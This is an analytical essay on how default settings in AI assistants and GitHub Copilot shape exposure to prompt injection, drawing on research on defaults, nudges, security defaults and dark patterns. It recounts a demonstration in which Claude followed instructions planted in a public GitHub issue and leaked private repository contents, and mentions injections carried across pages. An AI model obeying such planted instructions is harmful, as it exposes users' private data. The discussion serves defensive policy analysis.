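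In tests, the best models now resist nearly all attacks from fixed collections, so Cherny may be right about mass attacks not adapted to the product. But the evidence favours Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's view when a skilled attacker keeps revising the attack.

### What this means for defaults

If layered defences work as well as Cherny hopes, defaults matter much less. Suppose one attack in 100,000 succeeds and one item in 10,000 still carries an attack. Among a million people, about 73 would suffer a successful attack each year if their assistants read 200 items a day, compared with about two if they read 5. A company could reasonably decide that better answers for a million people justify the added risk, especially if the assistant can do little damage.

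At a success rate of 1 percent, about 70,000 of the same million people would fall victim each year if their assistants read 200 items a day, compared with about 1,800 if they read 5. If Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian are right that some attacks will always work, makers cannot rely on the model alone to offset the added risk, and limiting what the assistant reads by default remains one of the main ways to protect users.

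A narrow default helps less against an attacker who has chosen a particular victim. An attacker who knows that a financial controller is expecting an invoice can send a message about that invoice, and even an assistant that reads only five items a day will probably read the message.

The chance of a successful attack also depends on which model runs the feature. The web-page tests suggest that attacks may succeed much more often against a product that uses a small, cheap model for its automatic summaries than against the same company's best assistant. A broad default also makes the assistant read the most when it produces these summaries.

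## How often do people keep the default they are given?

A default that lets an assistant read 200 items a day does more harm than a 5-item limit only if people leave the setting unchanged.

The share of people who keep a default is easily confused with the default effect, which is the share who end up with a feature when it starts on, minus the share who end up with it when it starts off. Suppose 90 percent of users have memory on when it starts on, and 80 percent have it on when it starts off. Then 90 percent keep the first default, but the default effect is only 10 percentage points, because most users would have turned memory on themselves.

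### Why people leave a setting alone

Psychologists usually give three reasons, which Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, call ease, endorsement and endowment.

People may keep a default because of ease, the effort they save by doing nothing. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards. It later began to require a notarised statement, which made the default much harder to leave. If effort keeps people on an assistant's defaults, a switch beside the text box should get far more use than the same switch four menus deep. Even people who care about a setting will probably tire of turning it off if it comes back on in every new conversation, as Gemini's Personal Intelligence does.

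Endorsement means that people take the default as a recommendation. An employee may assume that the IT department checked the assistant's connectors before switching them on. If this is why people keep a default, it should have less influence on those who distrust whoever set it, and making the switch easier to find would change little. A notice explaining the default would not necessarily weaken its influence. When researchers pooled 23 publications comparing open and covert nudges, they found that openness slightly strengthened the effect on behaviour, though nearly all the studies took place online or in a laboratory.

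Endowment means that people treat the default as something they already have and judge any change as a gain or a loss relative to it, with losses generally weighing more. Someone whose assistant has always searched their mailbox will feel that turning this off is a loss, while someone who never had the feature may not miss it. A maker that narrows an existing default should therefore expect more complaints than one that starts with a narrow one.

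Many software users also don't know that a setting exists. They keep the default without weighing the effort of changing it or taking it as advice, and a better-designed settings page won't help them because they never open it.

### Pensions

The best-known evidence comes from an American company that changed how employees joined its 401(k), a workplace retirement savings plan. Until April 1998, employees had to sign up. From then on, the company enrolled new employees automatically, put 3 percent of their pay into a low-risk fund, and let them leave or change the rate at any time. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) compared people hired in the year before the change with those hired in the year after it, when each group had worked there for 3 to 15 months. Participation was 37 percent in the earlier group and 86 percent in the later one.

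The company had dropped a one-year waiting period at the same time, which could have explained part of the rise. To check, Madrian and Shea compared two groups that both had to sign up, only one of which had waited the full year. Their participation rates were almost identical, at 48.7 and 49.4 percent, so automatic enrolment probably accounts for nearly all of the rise.

The default 3 percent rate had as much influence as automatic enrolment itself. Of the automatically enrolled participants, 76 percent were still contributing exactly 3 percent, a rate that only 11 percent of participants in the earlier group had chosen. Madrian and Shea estimate that about 12 percent of the new employees were at 3 percent but would have joined the plan anyway and saved more if there had been no default. An assistant's defaults could similarly give a feature to people who would not have asked for it, and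 set its scope for people who would have asked for a different one.

Automatic enrolment also reduced the differences in participation between groups of employees. Participation ranged from 13 percent in the lowest pay band to 68 percent in the highest without automatic enrolment, and from 80 to 95 percent with it. The default had the largest effect on the people least likely to sign up themselves. If the same holds for assistants, a wide default mainly affects people who would never have connected a mailbox on their own, and they may also know the least about prompt injection.

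Later experiments found differences of the same size. *Automating Short-Term Payroll Savings* (Berk, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested automatic enrolment in savings accounts at British employers. In one experiment, participation after nine months was 48 percentage points higher with automatic enrolment. In another, which covered 3,605 employees, the difference was also 48 points in their eighteenth month at work. Most people who keep the default in their first week seem to keep it for a year and a half.

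The effect on wealth is much smaller. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) followed nine 401(k) plans and found that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only 0.6 percent of income. Employees change jobs often, and many withdraw the money when they do. Some plans raise the contribution rate automatically each year, and only 40 percent of employees with that default accepted the first increase. People evidently resist a default that keeps increasing more than one that is set once.

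### Organ donation

In an online experiment, the default affected whether people chose to be organ donors. Researchers asked 161 people to imagine moving to a new state and either confirming or changing their donor status. Forty-two percent chose to be donors when the default was not to donate, compared with 82 percent when the default was to donate and 79 percent when they had to choose without a default. Changing the answer took one mouse click, so effort is unlikely to explain the difference.

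The third group matters most for judging a default. Its results suggest that most people were willing to donate, and that the opt-in default kept them from what they would have chosen.

Records from European countries show a wider gap. In four countries where people had to register as organ donors, between 4 and 28 percent had done so. In seven countries that presumed consent, between 86 and nearly 100 percent had not opted out. The Netherlands remained at 28 percent after sending out more than 12 million letters asking people to register.

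However, not opting out is a weak form of consent, and counting someone as a donor does not guarantee a transplant. Doctors may still ask the family, and hospitals need the staff and equipment to act in time. The same researchers estimated that presumed consent raised actual donations from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, a far smaller change than in the registers. In *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024) looked at five countries that had switched to presumed consent, including Argentina, Sweden and Wales, and found no increase after the switch. *Crowding out effects of opt-out defaults*, which covers countries that switched between 2000 and 2023, estimates an average rise of 7 percent in deceased donors, but this is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

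Relatives or a lack of hospital capacity can keep a donor registration from leading to a transplant, but nothing similar comes between an assistant's setting and its effect. If automatic retrieval is on and the user asks about Thursday, the product searches the mailbox. Donor registration figures are therefore a closer guide to exposure than transplant figures, at least among people who use the assistant.

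### The average effect, and the dispute about it

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results comparing opt-in and opt-out defaults, covering 73,675 people. The average effect size (d) was 0.68 standard deviations. In the studies with a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by an average of 27 percentage points.

Results varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed none, and two went the other way. Defaults worked better for purchases than for other choices and worse for environmental ones. White (2021) reports in *The Limits of Defaults* that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects. For example, one donation default did not raise donations.

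To find out why the effects varied, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two people rate how strongly each study's design involved the three causes. Defaults had larger effects when the design made them look like a recommendation or the status quo. Effort made no detectable difference, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't matter, because the ratings were rough and few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch, which differs greatly across commercial software.

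#### Do nudges work at all?

Defaults are one kind of nudge, an intervention that changes how a choice is presented without removing options or altering the financial stakes. Other nudges include reminders, simpler letters and telling people what their neighbours do. The evidence for nudges as a whole drew heavy criticism in 2022.

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, 2022) combined more than 200 publications and reported a small to medium average effect (d = 0.43). It also reported signs of publication bias, which arises when researchers and journals publish successes but not failures. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that estimates how many unsuccessful studies are missing, and the average fell to 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi,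 Higney and colleagues, 2022) applied three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

Others replied that an average over such different studies means little. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91 percent of the published effects are positive and that the corrections assume true effects spread evenly around their average. Under that assumption, the shortage of negative results must mean that researchers hid them. But the same pattern would appear if most nudges did almost nothing, a few did a lot, and hardly any backfired, and the data fit both explanations. Replication Index estimates, using a method that looks only at the positive results, that about seven in ten of the significant ones would succeed again if someone repeated the study exactly. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier's team accepts that the variation between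 studies is an important issue.

In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) avoided the problem of missing studies by obtaining every trial that two American government nudge teams had run. Across 126 trials and more than 23 million people, the average nudge raised the share who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points. In 26 comparable academic papers, the average was 8.7 points. The academic trials were much smaller, with a median of 484 people per group against about 10,000, and an effect has to be larger to count as a success in a small trial. In the published version, they attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication.

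#### What is left for defaults

Very little of this criticism was about defaults. DellaVigna and Linos excluded default changes from their main comparison and noted that defaults tend to have larger effects. They had only one such trial to exclude, because government teams can seldom change a default. Szaszi and colleagues saw no reason to expect large and consistent effects from nudges in general, but they named defaults as an exception.

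Maier and colleagues come closest to a challenge. Their estimated effect for "structure" nudges, which include defaults and other changes to how options are arranged, fell from 0.58 to 0.12 after correction, and they describe the evidence as undecided. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.23, with odds of about three to one in favour of a real effect. For nudges that only supply information, they found clear evidence of no effect.

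Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for publication bias in their own collection and found, if anything, that studies with large effects were missing. This is only mildly reassuring, because their method is unreliable when results vary this much. The pension and payroll studies are firmer evidence, because they followed thousands of employees making real decisions about their own money and found differences of nearly 50 points. Even if publication bias considerably exaggerates the average default effect, it would not erase differences that large.

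The 27-point average is a poor predictor of the effect of any one default. It combines results for pensions, green electricity and vaccinations, and the effect for an assistant's mailbox search could plausibly be 5 points or 60.

### What people do with software settings

In 2011 the usability researcher Jared Spool described asking Microsoft Word users to send in their settings files. Fewer than 5 percent had changed any setting. Automatic saving was off by default in that version, and people who had lost work told Spool they assumed Microsoft had a good reason for that. According to Spool, nobody had decided to turn it off; a programmer had just filled the settings file with zeros. The study was informal and included only people who chose to reply, but it is an example of users treating an accidental default as a recommendation.

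Privacy choices show a similar pattern. Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse (2002) asked people who had just completed an online health survey whether they wanted to hear about more surveys. 48 percent agreed when they had to tick a box to say yes, and 96 percent agreed when they had to tick a box to say no. The table compares this result with two of the earlier ones and lists the share who kept each default separately from the default effect.

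| Choice | Kept the default when it was "yes" | Kept the default when it was "no" | Default effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the pension plan | 86% | 63% | 49 |
| Becoming an organ donor (online experiment) | 82% | 58% | 40 |
| Hearing about more surveys | 96% | 52% | 48 |

In all three cases, people switched away from the "no" default much more often than from the "yes" default. Each option had some benefit, so a fair number of people took the trouble to turn it on. Few people would search the menus for something they didn't want.

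#### Search engines

Default search engines provide the best recent field evidence, because people use them every day and can change them in under a minute. In the American antitrust case against Google, the court found in 2024 that Bing handled about 80 percent of searches in Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default. Google dominates almost everywhere else. Edge users are an unusual group, however, because many people who care which browser they use have already installed another one, leaving those most inclined to accept what came with the computer.

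An experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned American desktop users to different conditions. When the researchers made Google users actively choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. When they changed the default to Bing for other users, many never changed it back, so the small rise in the first group doesn't prove that people use Google because they prefer it. Among users who accepted payment to try Bing for two weeks, a third wanted to keep it.

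These results fit together if many people have a mild preference, based partly on habit, and pay little attention to which search engine they are using. They name the familiar one when asked, but if someone switches them to another, they keep the new one. For assistants, this means that even if most users said in a survey that they like a wide setting, that would not show that they would have turned it on themselves, or that they would object if the maker turned it off.

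### Security defaults that changed for everyone

Three changes to security defaults, two by Microsoft and one by Google, come close to natural experiments on whether a safer default reduces successful attacks. None had a randomly chosen comparison group, and in two cases the company that made the change also measured the result.

#### Office macros

A macro is a small program inside a document. For years, criminals emailed Word and Excel files whose macros installed malware. Office did not run these macros automatically, but it showed a yellow bar with a button to enable them. The attackers wrote documents that persuaded people to press it. In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet and remove the button. Anyone who needed the macro would have to unblock the file in its properties. Microsoft began the rollout that spring, paused it in July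 after complaints, and resumed it later that month.

In the attack campaigns that the email security company Proofpoint saw, the use of macros fell by about 66 percent between October 2021 and June 2022, while the use of other carriers, such as disk-image files, compressed archives and Windows shortcuts, rose by nearly 175 percent.

Most of that fall came before the new default had reached most users, so blocked macros can't have caused it. Microsoft had already begun to disable an older type of Excel macro, and attackers seem to have reacted to the announcements. They also kept sending malware. Proofpoint counted campaigns, not infected computers, so we can't tell from its figures whether fewer people were harmed. The attackers' substitutes for macros often required the victim to open an archive and then a file inside it, so they probably lost some victims.

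#### AutoRun

A Windows feature called AutoRun used to offer to run a program as soon as someone plugged in a USB stick. Malware used it to spread between computers. Windows 7 shipped with AutoRun off for USB sticks, and in February 2011 Microsoft released an update that did the same for the older Windows XP and Vista.

Microsoft measured the result with its malware removal tool, which runs on hundreds of millions of computers. By May 2011, infections per scanned computer from malware families that exploited AutoRun had fallen by 59 percent on XP and 74 percent on Vista, compared with 2010. That is a large drop given that several of these families could also spread over networks or by guessing weak passwords, and the change affected only one route. But the tool counted only the families it could remove, so the figures would not include infections from any attackers who had switched to new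 malware.

AutoRun is the case of the three that most resembles automatic retrieval. It let a stranger's content run on a computer before the user had asked for anything, and hardly anybody missed the convenience once it was turned off.

#### Two-step login at Google

Two-step login requires a second proof of identity, such as a tap on a phone, after the password. Google had offered it since 2011, but in 2018 one of its engineers said that fewer than 10 percent of active accounts used it. In late 2021, Google began enrolling people automatically. By February 2022 it had enrolled more than 150 million, and it reported that break-ins among those accounts had fallen by half.

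Google enrolled people who already had a suitable phone or recovery method on file, so the result may not apply to everyone. It did not say how many of them later turned the feature off. Still, automatic enrolment added a very large number of users within months. Before that, Google had spent years encouraging people to turn the feature on, and fewer than one account in ten had it on.

Some attackers adapted by stealing cookies, the small files that keep a browser signed in. A stolen cookie lets an attacker skip both login steps. In October 2021, Google's threat researchers described a campaign that used this old technique against YouTube creators, and suggested that the spread of two-step login might be one reason for its revival. But stealing a cookie usually requires getting malware onto the victim's computer, which is considerably harder than trying a leaked password on a million accounts.

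Attackers will probably respond to a narrower default on assistants in the same way. If products stopped loading mail from unknown senders, more injections would arrive through shared files or colleagues' hijacked accounts. Those routes take more effort per victim, so total harm should still fall, but counting blocked emails would overstate the drop.

### How far does this apply to AI assistants?

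Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI do not appear to publish how many people turn off memory, disconnect a mailbox or change a permission level. Any estimate for assistants therefore has to come from these older cases, which differ from assistants in several ways.

At work, an administrator chooses before the employee does. Suppose, for illustration, that a connector starts on at both levels, and that 90 percent of administrators and 85 percent of those administrators' employees leave it on. About 77 percent of employees then have it. If it starts off at both levels, and 10 percent of administrators and 20 percent of their employees turn it on, only 2 percent have it. Two defaults in a row can therefore produce a much larger relative difference than either alone. Administrators may well be less passive than consumers, since reviewing settings is part of their job and they can lose their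 jobs over mistakes. But one administrator who doesn't review the settings can leave thousands of people on the default.

A pension plan might change its rules once in a decade, but assistants gain new features every few weeks, often with their own settings, so a level of attention that is enough for a pension is not enough for an assistant. If a careful user narrows nine out of ten wide defaults, then after twelve new features with wide defaults, the chance that at least one is still wide is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72 percent.

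Many people will also want the wide setting, because they installed the assistant to save time and it does that by searching the mailbox. In the organ donation experiment, one group had to choose without a default, which made it possible to distinguish preference from inertia. Makers of assistants could run the same test on new users. If 80 percent of the new users given no default chose automatic retrieval, an opt-in default would leave many people without something they wanted, but if 30 percent did, an opt-out default would give it to most people against their preference.

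Even that test would only show what people want given what they know. People can quickly judge a search engine by its results, but someone who lets an assistant read mail from strangers gets better answers every day and sees nothing of the risk until an attack succeeds. They will therefore tend to conclude from experience that the wide setting is fine.

The earlier estimate was 70,000 victims a year per million people at 200 items a day, and 1,800 at 5. By that rough estimate, a narrow default that moved 27 percent of a million people from the higher risk to the lower one would spare about 18,000 of them each year. An effect as large as the one on pension enrolment would spare about 33,000. If the success rate were a thousand times lower, the same effects would spare between 20 and 35 people a year, and the inconvenience to everybody else would be much harder to justify.

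## Who sets these defaults, and when do they count as dark patterns?

So many people keep default settings that whoever sets them decides what a large share of assistants read. In consumer products, the maker sets them. In a workplace, an administrator can overrule the maker, but the maker decides what happens if the administrator makes no choice. In 2026, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, reversed its rule for that situation in its coding assistant.

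### GitHub Copilot's reversal

GitHub Copilot, a separate product from Microsoft 365 Copilot, writes, explains and reviews code. Large customers manage it both for the enterprise (usually the whole company) and for the organisations inside it (often departments or subsidiaries). According to GitHub, an enterprise administrator can turn most features on or off for everybody, or let the organisations decide. If the administrator chooses none of these options, the policy is "unconfigured".

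In November 2025, GitHub fixed an error that had sometimes let organisations turn on a feature when their enterprise had made no decision about it. After the fix, such features were disabled by default, and GitHub said policies would remain restricted "unless the enterprise admin explicitly enables or delegates the policy". Organisations that had already turned a feature on kept it.

GitHub made an exception to this rule in the same month, when it introduced a policy for agent mode, in which Copilot carries out a series of changes in the programmer's editor, and turned the policy on by default. Every user already had agent mode, and GitHub (2025) said it wanted to prevent disruption.

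The reversal began with Copilot's language models. GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) announced in July that newly released models would be on by default, so administrators would no longer have to turn on each one. They can opt out with a single control. GitHub began enforcing this in late August and announced the same approach for features on 24 September. Digital Matters' *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026) quotes the documentation: "If you don't take action, unconfigured features will be enabled on October 22."

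GitHub gave administrators 28 days to choose one of three settings. "Enabled" turns on current and future features. "Disabled" keeps them off until an administrator approves them, and "Let organizations decide" leaves the choice to each organization. If nobody chooses, "Enabled" applies. A banner on the settings page showed administrators how many of their policies were unconfigured, and GitHub promised to keep every explicit choice they had already made.

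The change seems to have arrived slowly. Makhana Mornings' *GitHub Copilot’s defaults need a deliberate decision* (2026) describes 22 October as the start of a gradual rollout and notes that GitHub's documentation still listed the policy as inactive that day. Three days later, it still described the policy as coming soon.

GitHub left open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and models that require data retention off by default, according to its *Global model policy generally available*. GitHub also explains that a person who belongs to several organisations gets Copilot's indexing of code stored outside GitHub only if all of them have turned it on. For most other features, the least restrictive organisation's setting applies, so one organisation's choice can widen what Copilot does for someone whose other organisation turned those features off.

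| Copilot setting | What happens if no administrator chooses |
|---|---|
| Features, under the November 2025 rule | Off for the enterprise's organisations |
| Released models, from late August 2026 | On |
| Released features, under the policy announced in September 2026 | On |
| Preview features | Off |
| Open-weight models and models that require data retention | Off |
| Indexing of code stored outside GitHub | Off |

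GitHub argues that the new default lets users get the latest features and models without waiting for an administrator. This is a real benefit, because in a large company a useful feature can stay off for months if nobody has looked at the settings page.

Opting out also creates work. GitHub is retiring ten models between 16 November and 18 December 2026, and the suggested replacements turn on automatically unless an administrator has turned off the global default or disabled the model. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements* points out that the customers who reviewed the setting most carefully now have to enable replacements by hand, or their developers lose a working model.

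### What the change lets Copilot read

The policy for MCP servers matters most for exposure among those the new default covers. It determines whether these servers can run in Copilot, according to GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company*. Digital Matters and the consultancy Convective both list it as in scope. Convective's *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22* calls it the setting with the most reach and the one Convective would never leave to a default. Convective sells help with such settings, but its reason is sound, since MCP servers let Copilot reach tools and data outside the code.

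Turning the policy on allows developers to use MCP servers in Copilot, but somebody still has to add a server. Suppose a company has never opened its MCP policy. Under the 2025 rule, its developers could not use MCP servers in Copilot. Under the new rule, a developer can connect Copilot to an issue tracker (a shared list of bug reports and requests) by editing a configuration file, even though nobody at the company has decided that this is acceptable.

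Copilot may then use the connection in more places than the developer intended. Any MCP servers a team has set up for Copilot's cloud agent, which works on programming tasks on GitHub's servers, automatically apply to Copilot's code reviews. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) gives issue trackers, documentation systems and service catalogues as examples of what a review can now draw on. Two servers are on by default for reviews, one for GitHub and one for Playwright, a tool that controls a web browser.

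GitHub gives code review read-only access to these servers. An injection therefore can't use them to change records, but it can still enter the context through them.

Issue trackers are a good place to plant an injection because anyone can file an issue on a public project. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated such an attack using GitHub's own MCP server. The researchers asked Claude to look at the open issues in a public project. Claude followed instructions in one of them, read the user's private projects and put what it found in a public proposal for a code change. A Copilot user might connect the same server and the same kind of content.

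GitHub recommends leaving the MCP policy on and, if necessary, limiting users to an approved list of servers. This is a reasonable compromise, but an administrator has to write the list. In November 2026, GitHub also introduced a control that blocks MCP servers that developers add from their own configuration files. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* notes that this control stays off until an administrator turns it on. A company that does nothing therefore gets the broad permission without either restriction.

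Even an administrator who opens the settings can misjudge them. Copilot has a policy named "Copilot can search the web", but GitHub says it does not affect the cloud agent's access to the internet. An administrator who turned it off could easily believe that Copilot had stopped reading public web pages.

### A default that Microsoft tightened

In July 2025 Microsoft began tightening a different default. Employees in many organisations had been able to let another company's app read their work files and SharePoint sites by approving a consent screen. Under the new default, they have to ask an administrator to approve the app, so someone responsible for security decides whether an outside AI assistant can read the company's files. Employees have to wait for that decision, and administrators have more requests to handle.

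Microsoft and GitHub belong to the same group, so a general attitude to security is unlikely to explain the difference. Microsoft restricted other companies' apps, while GitHub's change mainly promotes its own features. Both choices suit the company's commercial interests. That doesn't make either choice wrong, but it is a reason to expect companies to choose narrow defaults more readily for other companies' products than for their own. The MCP policy only partly fits this explanation because it also opens Copilot to servers run by outsiders.

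### What browser assistants collect

Researchers have to watch a product work to find out what it really takes in, because documentation only describes what it is supposed to take in. In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) did this for the ten most popular AI search assistants that run as Chrome extensions. They recorded everything each assistant sent, using a program placed between the browser and the internet. They visited ten public websites and ten private ones, such as a health portal and an email account. On each site they asked each assistant for a summary and then asked a follow-up question, for a total of 200 tests.

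None of the assistants tracked the user's scrolling and clicking in the background. But two, Sider and a small extension called Copilot, started generating an answer as soon as the user ran a Google search. Three others did so in some circumstances, and five ran only when the user started them.

The assistants differed most in how much of a page they took. Harpa collected the complete page on all 20 sites, including health records and private messages, although it was listed in Chrome's extension store as not collecting user data. Only Merlin also took what the user had typed into forms, such as a social security number on a tax refund page.

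Two assistants had much narrower designs. Perplexity sent only the page's address to its servers, which then fetched the page without being signed in as the user. It therefore could not read or summarise private pages. Wiseone asked for the user's consent on each new website. All ten assistants offered the same basic functions, so the makers that took everything did so by choice, not because the task required it.

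The study examined privacy and did not test injections, but two of its results are relevant to them. ChatGPT for Google and Wiseone kept the conversation going when the user moved to another website, so instructions on one page could in principle influence the assistant on the next. Harpa and the Copilot extension sent the user's entire chat history with every new question, so they could resend an injection in that history long after the user had left the page. The products may have changed since the study.

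Other audits cover the controls that users and administrators get. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) reviewed the policies, help pages and developer documentation of 22 companies and identified 32 candidate types of control for stopping or limiting what an AI product does. Because it reviewed only documentation, it can't show whether the controls work. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) comes closer to testing that by running artificial accounts on five commercial AI agents under three memory settings and recording how the agents respond. An auditor could test a mailbox connector the same way, by turning it off and checking whether the assistant's answers still include information from the mailbox.

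### The dispute over Gmail

In November 2025, social media posts and news articles claimed that Google had opted Gmail users in to AI training on their emails. The claim was about "smart features", settings that let Google use the content of Gmail, Chat and Meet for older features such as sorting mail into tabs and newer ones such as Gemini's summaries. Google replied that it had not changed anyone's settings, that the features had existed for years, and that it did not use Gmail content to train Gemini. Malwarebytes, a security company whose article had helped spread the claim, published a correction.

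A lawsuit filed in California in the same month, *Thele v. Google*, makes a different accusation. The plaintiff alleges that in October 2025 Google turned Gemini on by default for Gmail, Chat and Meet, where users previously had to opt in, and that this broke a state law against recording private communications without consent.

Much of the argument confused training on email with reading it. An assistant can read a mailbox every day without its maker training on any of the messages, and only the reading matters for prompt injection. A user who looked for a training switch after the news, and was reassured by Google's answer, would have had no reason to consider whether Gemini should be reading mail from strangers.

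Google's smart features are off by default in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Japan. Elsewhere, they are on by default for many users. Google already runs the product with both defaults, so it could presumably offer the narrower one everywhere. The episode also suggests that disclosure has limits, since a company that specialises in security could not tell from the settings page whether anything had changed, and an ordinary user would be unlikely to do better.

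### How researchers audit dark patterns

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into choices they would not make if informed and unpressured. Auditors usually can't observe what people would have chosen otherwise, so they look for design features that researchers or regulators have already listed.

For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Arunesh Mathur and colleagues wrote a program that visited about 53,000 product pages on 11,000 shopping websites and added products to the basket. The program grouped similar text, and the researchers reviewed the groups by hand. They found 1,818 dark patterns, such as countdown timers that restarted when they ran out. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites their main result, that 11 percent of the sites had at least one dark pattern. The true figure was probably higher, because the program read only text and would have missed tricks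 that relied on colour or layout. The researchers also identified 22 outside companies that supplied such designs ready-made, much as the CiteMET package supplies buttons that plant notes in an assistant's memory.

Midas Nouwens and colleagues (2020) checked the cookie consent banners on 680 popular British websites against three conditions they took from European law. Consent had to be an explicit act, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no optional box could start out ticked. Only 11.8 percent of the sites met all three.

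They then ran an experiment in which 40 people saw different banners as they browsed. Moving the refuse button off the first screen raised the share who consented by 22 to 23 percentage points. Showing more detailed choices on the first screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The experiment was small, but it measured what people did, not only how the banners looked. It suggests that, for assistants, an extra screen between the user and the off switch can change the outcome nearly as much as the default itself does in many studies.

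In early 2024, 26 privacy regulators together checked 1,010 websites and apps and found at least one deceptive design on 97 percent of them. That rate is about nine times the one in Mathur's crawl because the regulators looked at how people exercise privacy choices and counted long or difficult privacy policies, which 89 percent of the services had. Their narrower results are more useful. The least private option was the most obvious and easiest to select in 57 percent of cases, nearly 40 percent of services put obstacles in the way of privacy choices or information, and 35 percent repeatedly asked people who wanted to delete an account to reconsider.

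Some dark patterns appear only when someone tries to complete a task. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) cites a study of the procedures people follow to obtain the data a company holds on them. More than 68 percent of the procedures contained at least one dark pattern, most commonly obstruction. A program that examines single screens cannot find a pattern that develops over several steps, so the paper tests whether AI agents can go through such procedures themselves, using data brokers in California. Assistants' settings also need to be tested over several steps, because an auditor has to turn a connector off, start new conversations and check whether it comes back on.

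### Applying the criteria to an assistant

Four of the features that auditors look for are particularly relevant to what an assistant reads: preselection, obstruction, bundling and repeated asking.

Preselection means the maker's preferred option applies unless the user changes it. Every opt-out feature fits this description, including GitHub's new policy and Claude's memory for consumers. The criterion is easy to check, but it doesn't distinguish a convenience nearly everybody wants from a setting few would choose.

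Obstruction is easier to judge, because an auditor can count the steps it takes to turn a feature on and off. Connecting accounts to Gemini's Personal Intelligence takes a single tap, but anyone who wants it off for more than one conversation has to find the main settings. GitHub does better, because an administrator can refuse all new features with one control, and the refusal lasts. The administrator then has to approve replacement models later, but that is hard to call obstruction, since it follows from the customer's choice to approve everything.

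Bundling ties something people want to something they might refuse. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot's website chat, mobile chat and cloud agent would become one product with one policy, on by default. Customers who opt out lose Copilot on the website and in the mobile app. GitHub would also keep chats for the life of the account instead of 28 days. GitHub may have good technical reasons to maintain one product instead of three, and it told customers about the change a month ahead. Even so, this comes closer to a dark pattern than the October default, because an administrator who reads everything and knows what they want can no longer choose the chat without the agent or the longer retention.

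Repeated asking works because products often ask again after a user declines, and a single acceptance usually lasts. Suppose an assistant regularly invites users to connect their mailbox, and 90 percent of those who haven't connected it decline each time. After ten invitations, 65 percent of users will have connected it. Real users probably vary in how likely they are to accept, with some refusing every time, so the true figure would be lower. An auditor can check whether the invitation has a "don't ask again" option and whether the product respects it.

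An audit of screens would miss pressure that the assistant applies in conversation. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* studies assistants whose own operators have set them up to manipulate customers, and points out that the harm then takes the form of fluent advice. An assistant could similarly answer a question about Thursday by saying it would be far more helpful if it had access to the user's email. Saying so once, when the answer really was in the mailbox, would be useful, but saying so in every conversation would be a form of repeated asking that no settings page shows.

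### Is a disclosed opt-out default a dark pattern?

GitHub's defenders can say that every setting needs a default, and that a product with everything off may be nearly useless until someone configures it. GitHub announced its change four weeks ahead, showed administrators how many policies it would affect, and offered a single way to opt out. The people deciding were professionals whose job includes reading such notices. If an opt-out default were a dark pattern even under these conditions, almost all software would contain dark patterns, and the term would no longer distinguish GitHub from a website that hides the refuse button.

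Critics can reply that disclosure only helps people who read it. Disclosing a default does not appear to make people less likely to keep it, and a maker that changes one knows that many customers will not respond. Administrators who left a policy unconfigured in November 2025 also had GitHub's assurance that it would remain restricted, and might sensibly have left it alone for that reason, but a year later GitHub treated the same inaction as agreement. Most developers whose assistants will read more, and most customers whose data is in the company's systems, probably never saw the notice.

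GitHub faced similar criticism over individual accounts. Doolpa's *GitHub Begins Training Copilot on Free and Pro User Data (April 2026)* (2026) reports that GitHub began training its models on the prompts and code of people with Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opted out within 30 days. It also reports that developers on two discussion sites called the opt-out process a dark pattern. Business and Enterprise customers were exempt. The complaints are weak evidence about the design, since they come from people who noticed it. The exemption is stronger evidence because it suggests that GitHub expected customers with lawyers and large contracts to object.

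Disclosure matters, but less than whether informed administrators would choose the setting. If most would refuse it or attach conditions, the default works only because they aren't paying attention, even if a notice discloses it. By this standard, much of what GitHub turned on is probably unobjectionable. The MCP policy is doubtful, because an administrator who understood prompt injection might well want an approved list of servers first. A test that made administrators choose with no default would settle the question, but nobody has published one.

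GitHub may do something like this for its models. It says it is considering removing the option to follow the default, so that "every policy reflects an explicit, intentional choice rather than an inferred one". If it did the same for features, most of the criticism would no longer apply.

### What European law requires

A design can meet an auditor's criteria for a dark pattern without being illegal, and regulators can act only against designs that break the law. *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law* (2026) studies how regulators view automated detection, and its title evidently quotes one of them. Three European laws are relevant to an assistant's defaults, and each leaves a gap.

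The most direct rule is Article 25(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires an organisation to process, by default, only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. The rule covers how much data the organisation collects, how far it processes that data, how long it stores it and who can access it. The Irish data protection authority enforced the rule in 2023, when it fined TikTok €345 million, partly because children's accounts were public by default.

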